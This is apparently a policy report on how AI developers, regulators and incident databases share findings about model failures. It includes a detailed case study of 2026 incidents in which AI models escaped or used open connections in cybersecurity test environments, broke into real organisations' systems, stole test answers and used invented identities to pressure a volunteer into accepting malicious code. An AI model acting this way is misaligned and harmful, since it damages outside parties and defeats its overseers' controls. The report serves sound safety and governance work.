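Meserole adds that strengthening trusted channels is faster than building new institutions, and that a focused exchange keeps important findings from getting lost among minor ones. His organisation would benefit from that policy, but the Forum's exchange is already running, while the AI-ISAC is still a plan.

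The strongest objection to sharing only among Forum members is that it leaves out many of the systems at risk. In 2025, CERT/CC warned seven companies about two jailbreaks, and three of them (DeepSeek, Mistral and X) aren't in the Forum. SpaceXAI isn't a member either, and its Grok 4.5 was among the cheapest models to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. Attacks that work on strong models tend to work on weaker ones too, so developers outside the Forum may gain more from the members' findings than the members do.

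Many small developers lack the staff to test a raw jailbreak and have few findings to offer in return, so members of an exchange might object that they would mostly free-ride. Larger developers could still benefit from helping them, even if they get nothing back, because the public reaction to a disaster caused with a small company's model might hurt them too. The larger developers could send a finished test or a classifier, which takes less skill to use than a prompt and may reveal less.

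Makers of open-weight models can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, which is a reason to warn them of failures before they release the next version. The Forum includes Meta, which has released open models, but most other makers of such models are outside it.

Companies that deploy AI are also missing, although they often see failures first. A hospital or a factory may notice that an agent ignores a restriction long before the agent's developer does. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed in August 2026, is meant to include these companies. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a draft by an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations. Participants would report incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would notify the organisations affected and could publish tests and detection rules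 for everyone. It would cover both open and proprietary systems, and no single vendor could control its findings.

SAFE's emphasis on near misses is promising, since an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails rarely makes the news. But the proposal is still a draft, and the alliance launched without some of the industry's best-known companies, according to Muncaster (2026) in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. An exchange without the leading developers would lack the findings most likely to transfer. With more than 120 participants, it would also be a poor place to share a working biology jailbreak.

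Foreign companies are the hardest to include. American developers are unlikely to share failures with Chinese ones while using the same forum to catch Chinese companies copying their models. American developers can still reach Chinese ones through a neutral party such as CERT/CC, which warned DeepSeek and its American rivals in 2025.

Developers can meet these objections by sharing findings in stages. The few companies able to handle a dangerous prompt could receive it first, a wider group could get a test or a detection rule a few days later, and the public could get a general description after the fix. ISACs already use colour labels to show how widely information may be shared. The members shouldn't be the only ones to decide when a finding is shared more widely, though, because each extra week of secrecy keeps their competitors' products less safe than their own.

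The same companies may soon have more influence over the rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If they base its standards on failures they have discussed only among themselves, a smaller developer could fail a test for a flaw that nobody had told it about.

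## Reports to authorities and public incident records

A regulator could warn developers who are left out of a private exchange. It can demand reports from every company, and it doesn't compete with any of them. But a report helps other developers only if the regulator passes the lesson on. The new AI laws have detailed rules about what companies must report, but almost none about what regulators must share.

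### What goes in and what comes out

Wei and Heim found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Regime | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 | What the authority must send out |
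|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 | A yearly anonymised summary, to the legislature and governor |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Yearly reports |
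| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Depends on the delay to the high-risk rules | Notice to the European Commission |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | No warning to other developers |

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people,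 or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests meant to provoke such deception are exempt.

The report can be brief. The state's form must have fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. These details may be enough to alert an official, but another developer could rarely build a test from them.

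The state will release even less information than it collects. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027. If a developer reports an incident later that month, it may not appear in a summary until January 2028, when the model involved will probably be obsolete. Readers also couldn't learn from a total such as "two cases of deception" how the deception worked. The state may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't list other developers as recipients. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and even legislators may receive redacted versions, as CalMatters (2025) reported.

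Sending state reports to the federal government looks like the most promising route. If California sent a report to CAISI, the federal centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards, the centre's researchers could test other companies' models for the same failure. SB 53 permits the state to send the report but doesn't require anyone to run the tests.

Members of the public can also report incidents through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The yearly summary covers only incidents the office has reviewed, so it could leave out a report from the public.

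An amendment signed in March 2026 made New York's RAISE Act closely resemble California's law, according to the privacy association IAPP. The main difference is that New York requires reports sooner. A "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened is enough to require one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York's regulators can also write detailed rules, so they could perhaps arrange for warnings without a new law. Illinois requires independent audits of developers' safety practices, which Dunne (2026) describes as a first in the United States. An auditor with several clients might recognise the same fault at two companies, though its contracts may prevent it from telling them.

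Europe has two separate reporting duties. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The reporting period starts once the provider finds that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later (Taylor Wessing, 2025). This largely answers the industry's complaint that short deadlines force companies to guess at causes.

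National authorities can order a dangerous product off the market, which protects its users but not necessarily users of a rival product with the same fault. Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in many cases until December 2027. Until those rules apply, Article 73 will cover few systems.

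The other European duty, in Article 55, covers the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Developers can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must then show that they comply another way, according to the model evaluator METR (2026). The Commission has also said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

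Congress could still override the state laws. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed doing so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would override them and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The administration may also challenge some state laws under an executive order, according to KPMG. SB 53 was still in effect in November, when the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) advised California on how to carry it out. Sending reports to a single federal office might improve sharing, since that office would see failures from every developer, but only if the new law required it to warn others.

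### A harmless escape under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on ordinary programming tasks and forbids it to use the internet. The model finds a gap in the restriction, downloads a public file and finishes its task. This harms nobody, but other developers may have the same gap in their test systems, so a warning would help them.

| Regime | The model gets around the restriction | It also falsifies its log to hide this | It breaks into another company's server |
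|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No report | Possibly | Only if it also deceives its developer or does severe harm |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | No report | Possibly | As in California |
| Article 73 | No report | No report | Only if a high-risk system causes serious harm |
| EU code | No report | Probably no report | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |

None of the four would clearly cover the basic case. In California, the false log might count as deception, because a programming test isn't meant to provoke it. The developer would still have to decide that the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and two honest companies could easily disagree about that.

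SB 53 would not require a developer to report deception by a model in a test designed to elicit it, however alarming the result. This exception has a good reason, because without it developers that tested more thoroughly would have more to report. But developers are also most likely to discover deception in such tests.

Officials might also learn of the episode from developers' risk reports. Large developers must send California a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Those assessments have to consider models that get around oversight. Signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing the model. Engineers at other companies don't receive either document.

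In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A law that doesn't cover a successful break-in won't cover the same failure when it causes no harm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) says the incident was reportable in Europe and that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable there. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

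### Public records

Anyone can read the reports in a public incident database. Sean McGregor and colleagues opened the AI Incident Database in 2020 to help prevent repeated failures, and modeled it on aviation's accident records. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story. Editors check each report and group those about the same event under one number. The database now holds well over a thousand incidents.

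The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find incidents in the world's news. It can show broad trends, but its counts rise when journalists take more interest in a subject, even if failures don't become more common. The OECD's common reporting framework is a standard form with 29 fields, seven of them compulsory. According to Freshfields, the European Commission wants its own incident monitoring to match the framework where possible. That would make it easier to recognise the same failure in reports from two countries.

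MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme, launched in October 2024, works much like an ISAC. MITRE anonymises confidential reports and passes them on. In their survey of reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found that MITRE's system coordinates with other organisations but doesn't publish reports. The AI Incident Database publishes reports but doesn't coordinate in this way, so developers have to search it for entries that concern them.

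There is very little public evidence that any developer or deployer has changed a system because of an entry in one of these records. Researchers use the records to study patterns of harm, which is useful but doesn't fix the systems involved. Some changes may have gone unnoticed, since a company that adds a test after reading an entry has no reason to announce it. A company may also respond to the original news story rather than the database entry.

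Entries based on news stories are of limited use to engineers because the stories usually describe the harm in detail but leave out the model's version and the exact input. Someone could measure how much this matters by turning 50 entries into tests, running them on several companies' models and sending the developers a random half. If the models improved more on that half over the next six months, sending the tests would have helped. The experiment would cost little compared with running the databases for years without knowing whether the entries help developers.

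### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). The article defines an incident as any case in which a frontier model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox (a closed test environment), hijacking a website or trying to get around a monitor.

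That definition is much broader than any of the four regimes uses. It includes failed attempts, and some of the cases come from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the cases are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, so under a stricter definition many would count as near misses or test results.

The total also depends on how much testing the companies do. Mills reports that Anthropic and others run at least hundreds of thousands of tests. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it couldn't finish the task any other way. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 attempts, though the rate in ordinary work is presumably far lower. The total is therefore a poor measure of danger unless the number and type of runs are also known.

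No authority could treat each of these reports as a separate case. Spending half an hour on each of 30,000 reports would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years for one person. But many of the events will be repeats. If they came from 300 failure modes, an official could read three examples of each in 450 hours, or about 11 weeks. Software can first group the reports by which restriction the model got around and how.

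Officials reviewing reports could start with failures that affected someone else's system, then turn to those that a model concealed and those that other developers' models probably share. How often a failure was repeated should matter less, because one real break-in can be more serious than a thousand identical failed attempts in a sandbox.

The developer will have to do most of this sorting because it has the logs, but it may be tempted to put embarrassing cases in the low-priority pile. An authority can check by reading a random sample of that pile, which can expose a bad sorting method but won't find every important report. If the authority reads 300 low-priority reports and finds nothing serious, it can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the pile is serious, but in a pile of 29,000 that still allows for up to 290 serious cases.

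### Should reporting be compulsory?

The case for compulsory reporting is that it improves coverage and accountability. Under a voluntary scheme, a company with a bad record can stay silent. This matters more in AI than in aviation, where thousands of pilots can report and one pilot's silence makes little difference. If there are only six frontier developers and one doesn't take part, the record may miss a sixth of the failures, possibly the most serious ones.

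Opponents of mandatory reporting can reply that a law can make companies file reports but can't make them candid. A company that expects a lawsuit will ask its lawyers what it has to disclose, and will usually disclose no more than that. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI had publicly identified its own models as the source five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). The suit concerns OpenAI's safeguards, not its disclosure, but other companies may still conclude that it is safer to say less.

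The Frontier Model Forum, which would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, also argues that vague definitions in compulsory reporting rules would lead companies to report different things, making the results impossible to compare. That is a fair criticism of a badly written law, but voluntary reports are hardly more comparable, since each company decides what to send. A more serious problem with voluntary reporting is that when few reports come in, the public can't tell whether there were few failures or companies didn't report them.

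The fines in the present laws probably won't determine whether companies comply. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $3 million for repeat violations. A company with billions of dollars in revenue could easily pay either, so the damage to its reputation from being caught is likely to be the stronger deterrent.

Mandatory and confidential reporting can work together, as they do in aviation. Developers should have to report any case in which a model gets into someone else's system without permission, or deceives its developer in real use, whether or not it does harm. They could describe other near misses in confidence to a body that can't penalise them.

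But both kinds of report need a recipient who is required to pass the lesson on. California could require its emergency office, or a technical body acting for it, to send every frontier developer a description of each new failure mode within 30 days, without naming the company that reported it. With so few frontier developers, this would take little more than an email to each. It would also save far more time than cutting the companies' reporting deadline from 15 days to New York's 72 hours, which saves 12 days, because other developers may otherwise wait a year for a summary that doesn't tell them what to fix.

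## A test case from 2026: one faulty test environment, four AI companies

In July 2026, news of a faulty test environment reached several competing AI companies in just over a week, much faster than a yearly summary from a state office would have. The episode is therefore a good test of the assumption that recipients act on a warning in time. Most of the recipients acted quickly, but by then the failure had happened at all four companies.

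### Why the tests needed a sealed environment

Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can attack computers. A common method is the capture-the-flag exercise. Testers invent a company, hide secret information (the "flag") on one of its simulated machines, and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. They usually switch off the safeguards that block hacking in the public product, to learn what the model can do without them.

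In the exercise, the model has to attack a target and can choose its method. If the environment is connected to the internet, the model may attack somebody who never agreed to take part.

Irregular, a company that specialises in cybersecurity tests, ran them for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Some of its test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told the environments were offline. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models that had trouble reaching their simulated targets used basic techniques to break into real organisations' systems. In one exercise, the invented company shared its name with a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that models from several of its customers attacked that site.

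### From January to September

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target; Anthropic finds out in August |
| April | Earliest of the incidents that Anthropic finds in July |
| May | Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI reports that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its records and finds three incidents |
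| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes |
| 5 August | Meta discloses its case |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 18 September | Google confirms its case |

Sources disagree about when the problem began because they describe different companies' tests. Anthropic's July report gives April, and news stories about Google give May. Anthropic later discovered that the problem began in January, so models had been reaching the internet from this supplier's tests for about six months before anyone noticed.

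The Hugging Face breach belongs in the table because of what it prompted, but it had a different cause. Irregular had left a way out of its test environment, whereas OpenAI ran this test itself, in an environment that had no direct internet access but wasn't secure enough. As OpenAI (2026) explains, the models found an unknown flaw in the software that let them install programs, used it to get out, and then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

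### Looking for one failure and finding another

OpenAI's report led Anthropic to find failures in its own tests, even though Anthropic turned out to have a different problem. Two days after the report appeared, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found six runs in which Claude had attacked real systems. Four of them had hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months.

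Irregular, the supplier, then passed on the warning. It told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and it says it had notified all the relevant developers by late July. A supplier is well placed to do this because it knows which customers used the same tests, and because no developer has to tell a rival anything. It can also protect every customer with one repair. Irregular disabled the affected test, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the company cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way of containing them. That probably prevented further attacks, since Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release.

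METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

### Six months without detection

Irregular says the attacks were hard to spot because they happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. It also says that ordinary monitoring tools raise many alarms during a hacking test about hacking that the testers asked for.

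Anthropic's figures fit the first reason, since six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterward. If reviewers had read a random 1% of the records, they would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six runs.

But this explains only why nobody came across the attacks. The connection was open whether or not a model used it, and a tester could have discovered this by trying to load a web page from inside the environment. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that blocking internet access was a matter of "basic control measures".

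Each side may have relied on the other to check. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Having four large customers instead of one apparently made the fault more widespread without adding protection, even though more people could have noticed it.

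### Four announcements of one fault

Irregular says it timed its August account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", out of respect for their processes. But Google didn't comment publicly until five weeks later, although Irregular says it had told the relevant developers in July. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular says it waited for only "some of the relevant parties". Anyone who read "all relevant customers" in August would have concluded that three companies were affected.

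Press coverage sped up at least one of the announcements. Google confirmed its case on the day *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August, but Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident after *The Information* broke the story on 6 August.

The delays probably did little to cause further attacks, because Irregular had already fixed the fault and Anthropic had named Irregular and described the problem on 30 July. But they made the episode harder to understand. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that four companies independently losing control of their models would be evidence about the models' capabilities, while one badly configured environment is a problem of managing suppliers.

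Irregular overstates this point in its own favour. It describes the cases as "not materially separate incidents" and traces them to a single test scenario, but each of Anthropic's three incidents involved a different scenario. The computer scientist Alan Woodward objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause doesn't make several incidents into one. Irregular also gave no total number of incidents, so outsiders can't tell how many organisations its tests harmed.

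### A test that began four days after the warning

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the clearest case of a warning that didn't work. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, the institute began a cybersecurity test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code for an open-source project, but the volunteer refused. The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world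 harm.

The institute admits that it had long judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI's report could have prompted it to reconsider, but the report described models escaping from a sealed environment. The institute's agents already had open internet access and did not need to escape, so its staff may not have realised that the report was relevant to their own test.

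Anthropic had a more relevant warning to give. By Friday 24 July it knew that Mythos 5, running without its usual safeguards, had attacked outsiders during a test. Its July report lists only Irregular and the three affected organisations as notified the following Monday. If Anthropic had called every outside tester of Mythos 5 on Friday, the institute might never have started its test on Saturday. That is a lot to expect within a day, but a call on Monday might still have stopped the test a day sooner.

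### What the later reviews changed

Anthropic's first explanation was partly wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. On 9 September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' written reasoning. It now also blamed the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the internet was real and their willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

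Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. The researchers replayed parts of its run with stronger hints that the targets were real, and it mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may be more able to recognise a test, which would make the improvement less reassuring.

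A developer that acted only on the July account would have checked its test environments but not its models. Publishing early was still the right choice, because the advice about environments was correct and urgent, and Anthropic had warned that its understanding might change. But a recipient can't treat the first report as final. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not regard its own case as misalignment. It also reports that Gemini stopped once it had determined that the companies were real, so Google's judgement may be right for its own model.

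The September report also revealed the January incident. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of runs that turned out to have internet access, and staff came across them while gathering records for an independent review by METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that legal duties to report are weaker than they look, because they begin only when a company knows about an incident, and finding incidents is expensive. That is a fair concern for smaller developers, but most of the expense here went on making sure that no incidents had been missed. A much smaller search had found three of the four in a day.

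In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, in which Claude submitted forms on real websites or worked around access restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

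### Rules for test environments

The affected organisations have each tightened their own rules. Anthropic asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Block internet access by default, and confirm before each evaluation that the block works.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test.
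- Check that the task can be solved, because agents tend to look for other routes when it can't.
- Tell the model what it must not do. "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if the connection is open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor each run live, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding live monitoring. OpenAI (2026) promised to bring developers, evaluators and national institutes together to improve shared practice. Irregular promised a white paper but gave no date. In October, IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) mentioned a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. These efforts had apparently not produced a common standard by early December, so a supplier with four customers may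 have to satisfy four sets of rules.

### What an earlier warning would have needed

If someone had noticed the January attack immediately, the most useful warning would have been a short note to customers that some of Irregular's tests could reach the internet despite the instructions. The sender would also have asked customers to try loading a public web page from inside the environment before the next run, and to search old records for outside web addresses. The warning would probably have prevented the attacks in April and May, which depended on the open connection.

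Such a warning needn't describe how the model broke in or whom it attacked, so it would give an attacker almost no help. It could have gone to Irregular alone, but telling the customers too would have let them check the repair.

AISI needed to know that Mythos 5 would attack outsiders to finish a hard task, and that testers should therefore set explicit limits and watch each run. A warning about the connection would not have helped, because AISI had opened its own connection on purpose.

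OpenAI may have been able to prompt everyone's searches even earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes agents gaining administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. If OpenAI had told other developers and testers about the warning signs at the time, Anthropic might have searched its records weeks sooner, and the institute could have known about Mythos 5 before switching the internet on.

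## Legal barriers and legal protections

A company that wants to warn its competitors about a failure will usually ask its lawyers first whether the warning could break antitrust law, be used against the company in court, or disclose anyone's private data. American law permits most sharing of technical findings, but companies often can't be sure in advance that a particular disclosure is allowed, and one of the main statutes protecting them expires on 11 December 2026.

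### Antitrust law and technical facts

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

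Knowing a rival's plans makes it safer to compete less. If company A learns that B won't release its next model until March, A can postpone its own release without losing customers to B. If A learns instead that a certain jailbreak works on B's model, A can use that to fix its own model, but it still has to compete just as hard.

One message can contain both kinds of information. Suppose B writes that its unreleased model deletes files when it runs out of disk space, and that the release will therefore slip to March. A can use the first fact to test its own model but has no safety reason to know the release date, so B should leave the date out. Felstead discusses a more ambitious scheme in which developers tell each other when a model fails a safety threshold, and then all pause development. The notice alone is technical information, but a court could easily see the joint pause as an agreement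 to restrict output.

In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took a similar position on computer security, telling companies in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns (FTC, 2014). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014), the Department had earlier advised that one proposed exchange posed little antitrust risk if participants discussed only physical and cyber security, and not prices, purchasing or future product innovation.

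The last condition is awkward for AI developers because many of the most useful warnings concern unreleased models. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025.

The 2014 cybersecurity statement apparently still stands. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, but the Department of Justice said in a footnote that the withdrawal did not affect the statement. The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), and were still working on it in July. CEI, a free-market think tank, has asked them to explicitly protect work on AI safety in the new guidance.

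An ordinary exchange of information about flaws is unlikely to break American antitrust law. But the International Center for Law & Economics argues that uncertainty about the law may still lead companies to narrow, delay or abandon collaborations that would have been legal.

### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed federal safety requirements but replied that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws.

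Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their evidence includes the other leaders' public replies to Amodei on the day the essay came out. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

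The lawsuit is about the pace of development, so if the subscribers won, that wouldn't make it illegal to warn a rival about a jailbreak. But the subscribers may ask to see records of the companies' safety discussions, which is another reason to keep release plans out of those discussions.

Officials have shown little sympathy for a waiver. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the combination would protect established companies from challengers. Ferguson may be more open to guidance, since he voted against withdrawing the old collaboration guidelines in 2024.

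For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether companies that slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons need special protection. Most of those quoted opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of professional engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The court rejected this defence.

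Altman has the better case on sharing failures. An exchange of technical findings probably doesn't need new law, though a joint slowdown may. The companies could describe a proposed exchange to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the Department currently intends to challenge the exchange. The letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits, though a court might find it persuasive.

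An older statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, could reduce the remaining antitrust risk. Felstead thinks its definition of a joint venture covers some safety collaborations. Courts judge such ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The statute excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would help with exchanging jailbreaks but not with a joint pause.

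European Union law forbids formal agreements and looser "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Exchanging future prices or other commercial plans can break this law, even at a single meeting. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Sharing technical warnings is much safer, but companies have to assess their own arrangements and should leave out the same commercial details as they would in the United States.

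### A written warning as evidence

Suppose a developer writes to its competitors in March that its agent sometimes deletes customers' files. In May, before the developer has fixed the problem, the agent destroys a hospital's records. The hospital can use the March letter to show that the developer knew about the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that this prospect could discourage developers from documenting risks. It could also make them reluctant to acknowledge reports from outsiders.

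Ignoring a warning can be just as damaging in court. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the usual idea of negligence as a formula. A precaution is required if

B < PL,

where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Courts don't usually calculate these numbers, but the formula shows how a warning changes a recipient's position.

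In a hypothetical example, checking for a flaw costs $5,000, and the flaw could cause a $10 million loss. A developer with no particular reason to suspect the flaw might reasonably put its probability at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is then $1,000, so skipping the check is defensible. If a competitor reports the same flaw in a similar model, the probability might rise to 1 in 100. The expected loss is then $100,000, and a developer that still doesn't check will have trouble defending itself.

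A company's lawyers may fear receiving warnings as well as sending them. But even if a developer stays silent, the other side in a lawsuit can usually demand its logs and internal messages. If those show that the developer knew about a danger and did nothing, a jury may award punitive damages. A dated record of a prompt investigation would help the developer show that it had been careful.

Federal courts also don't accept a repair made after an injury as proof that the company was negligent. This rule removes one reason not to fix a flaw, but it often doesn't protect the investigation that led to the repair.

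Companies sometimes try to protect investigations of failures with legal privilege. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a separate rule protects material prepared for litigation. Neither makes the underlying facts secret. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, although the bank had commissioned the report through a law firm. The court found that the bank would have needed a similar report anyway for business reasons.

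Sending a privileged report to a competitor usually gives up the privilege, unless the companies share a legal interest. A practical solution is to keep the lawyers' advice in an internal document and send the competitor a separate, short technical note that describes the failure without discussing who was to blame, although the note can still be used as evidence.

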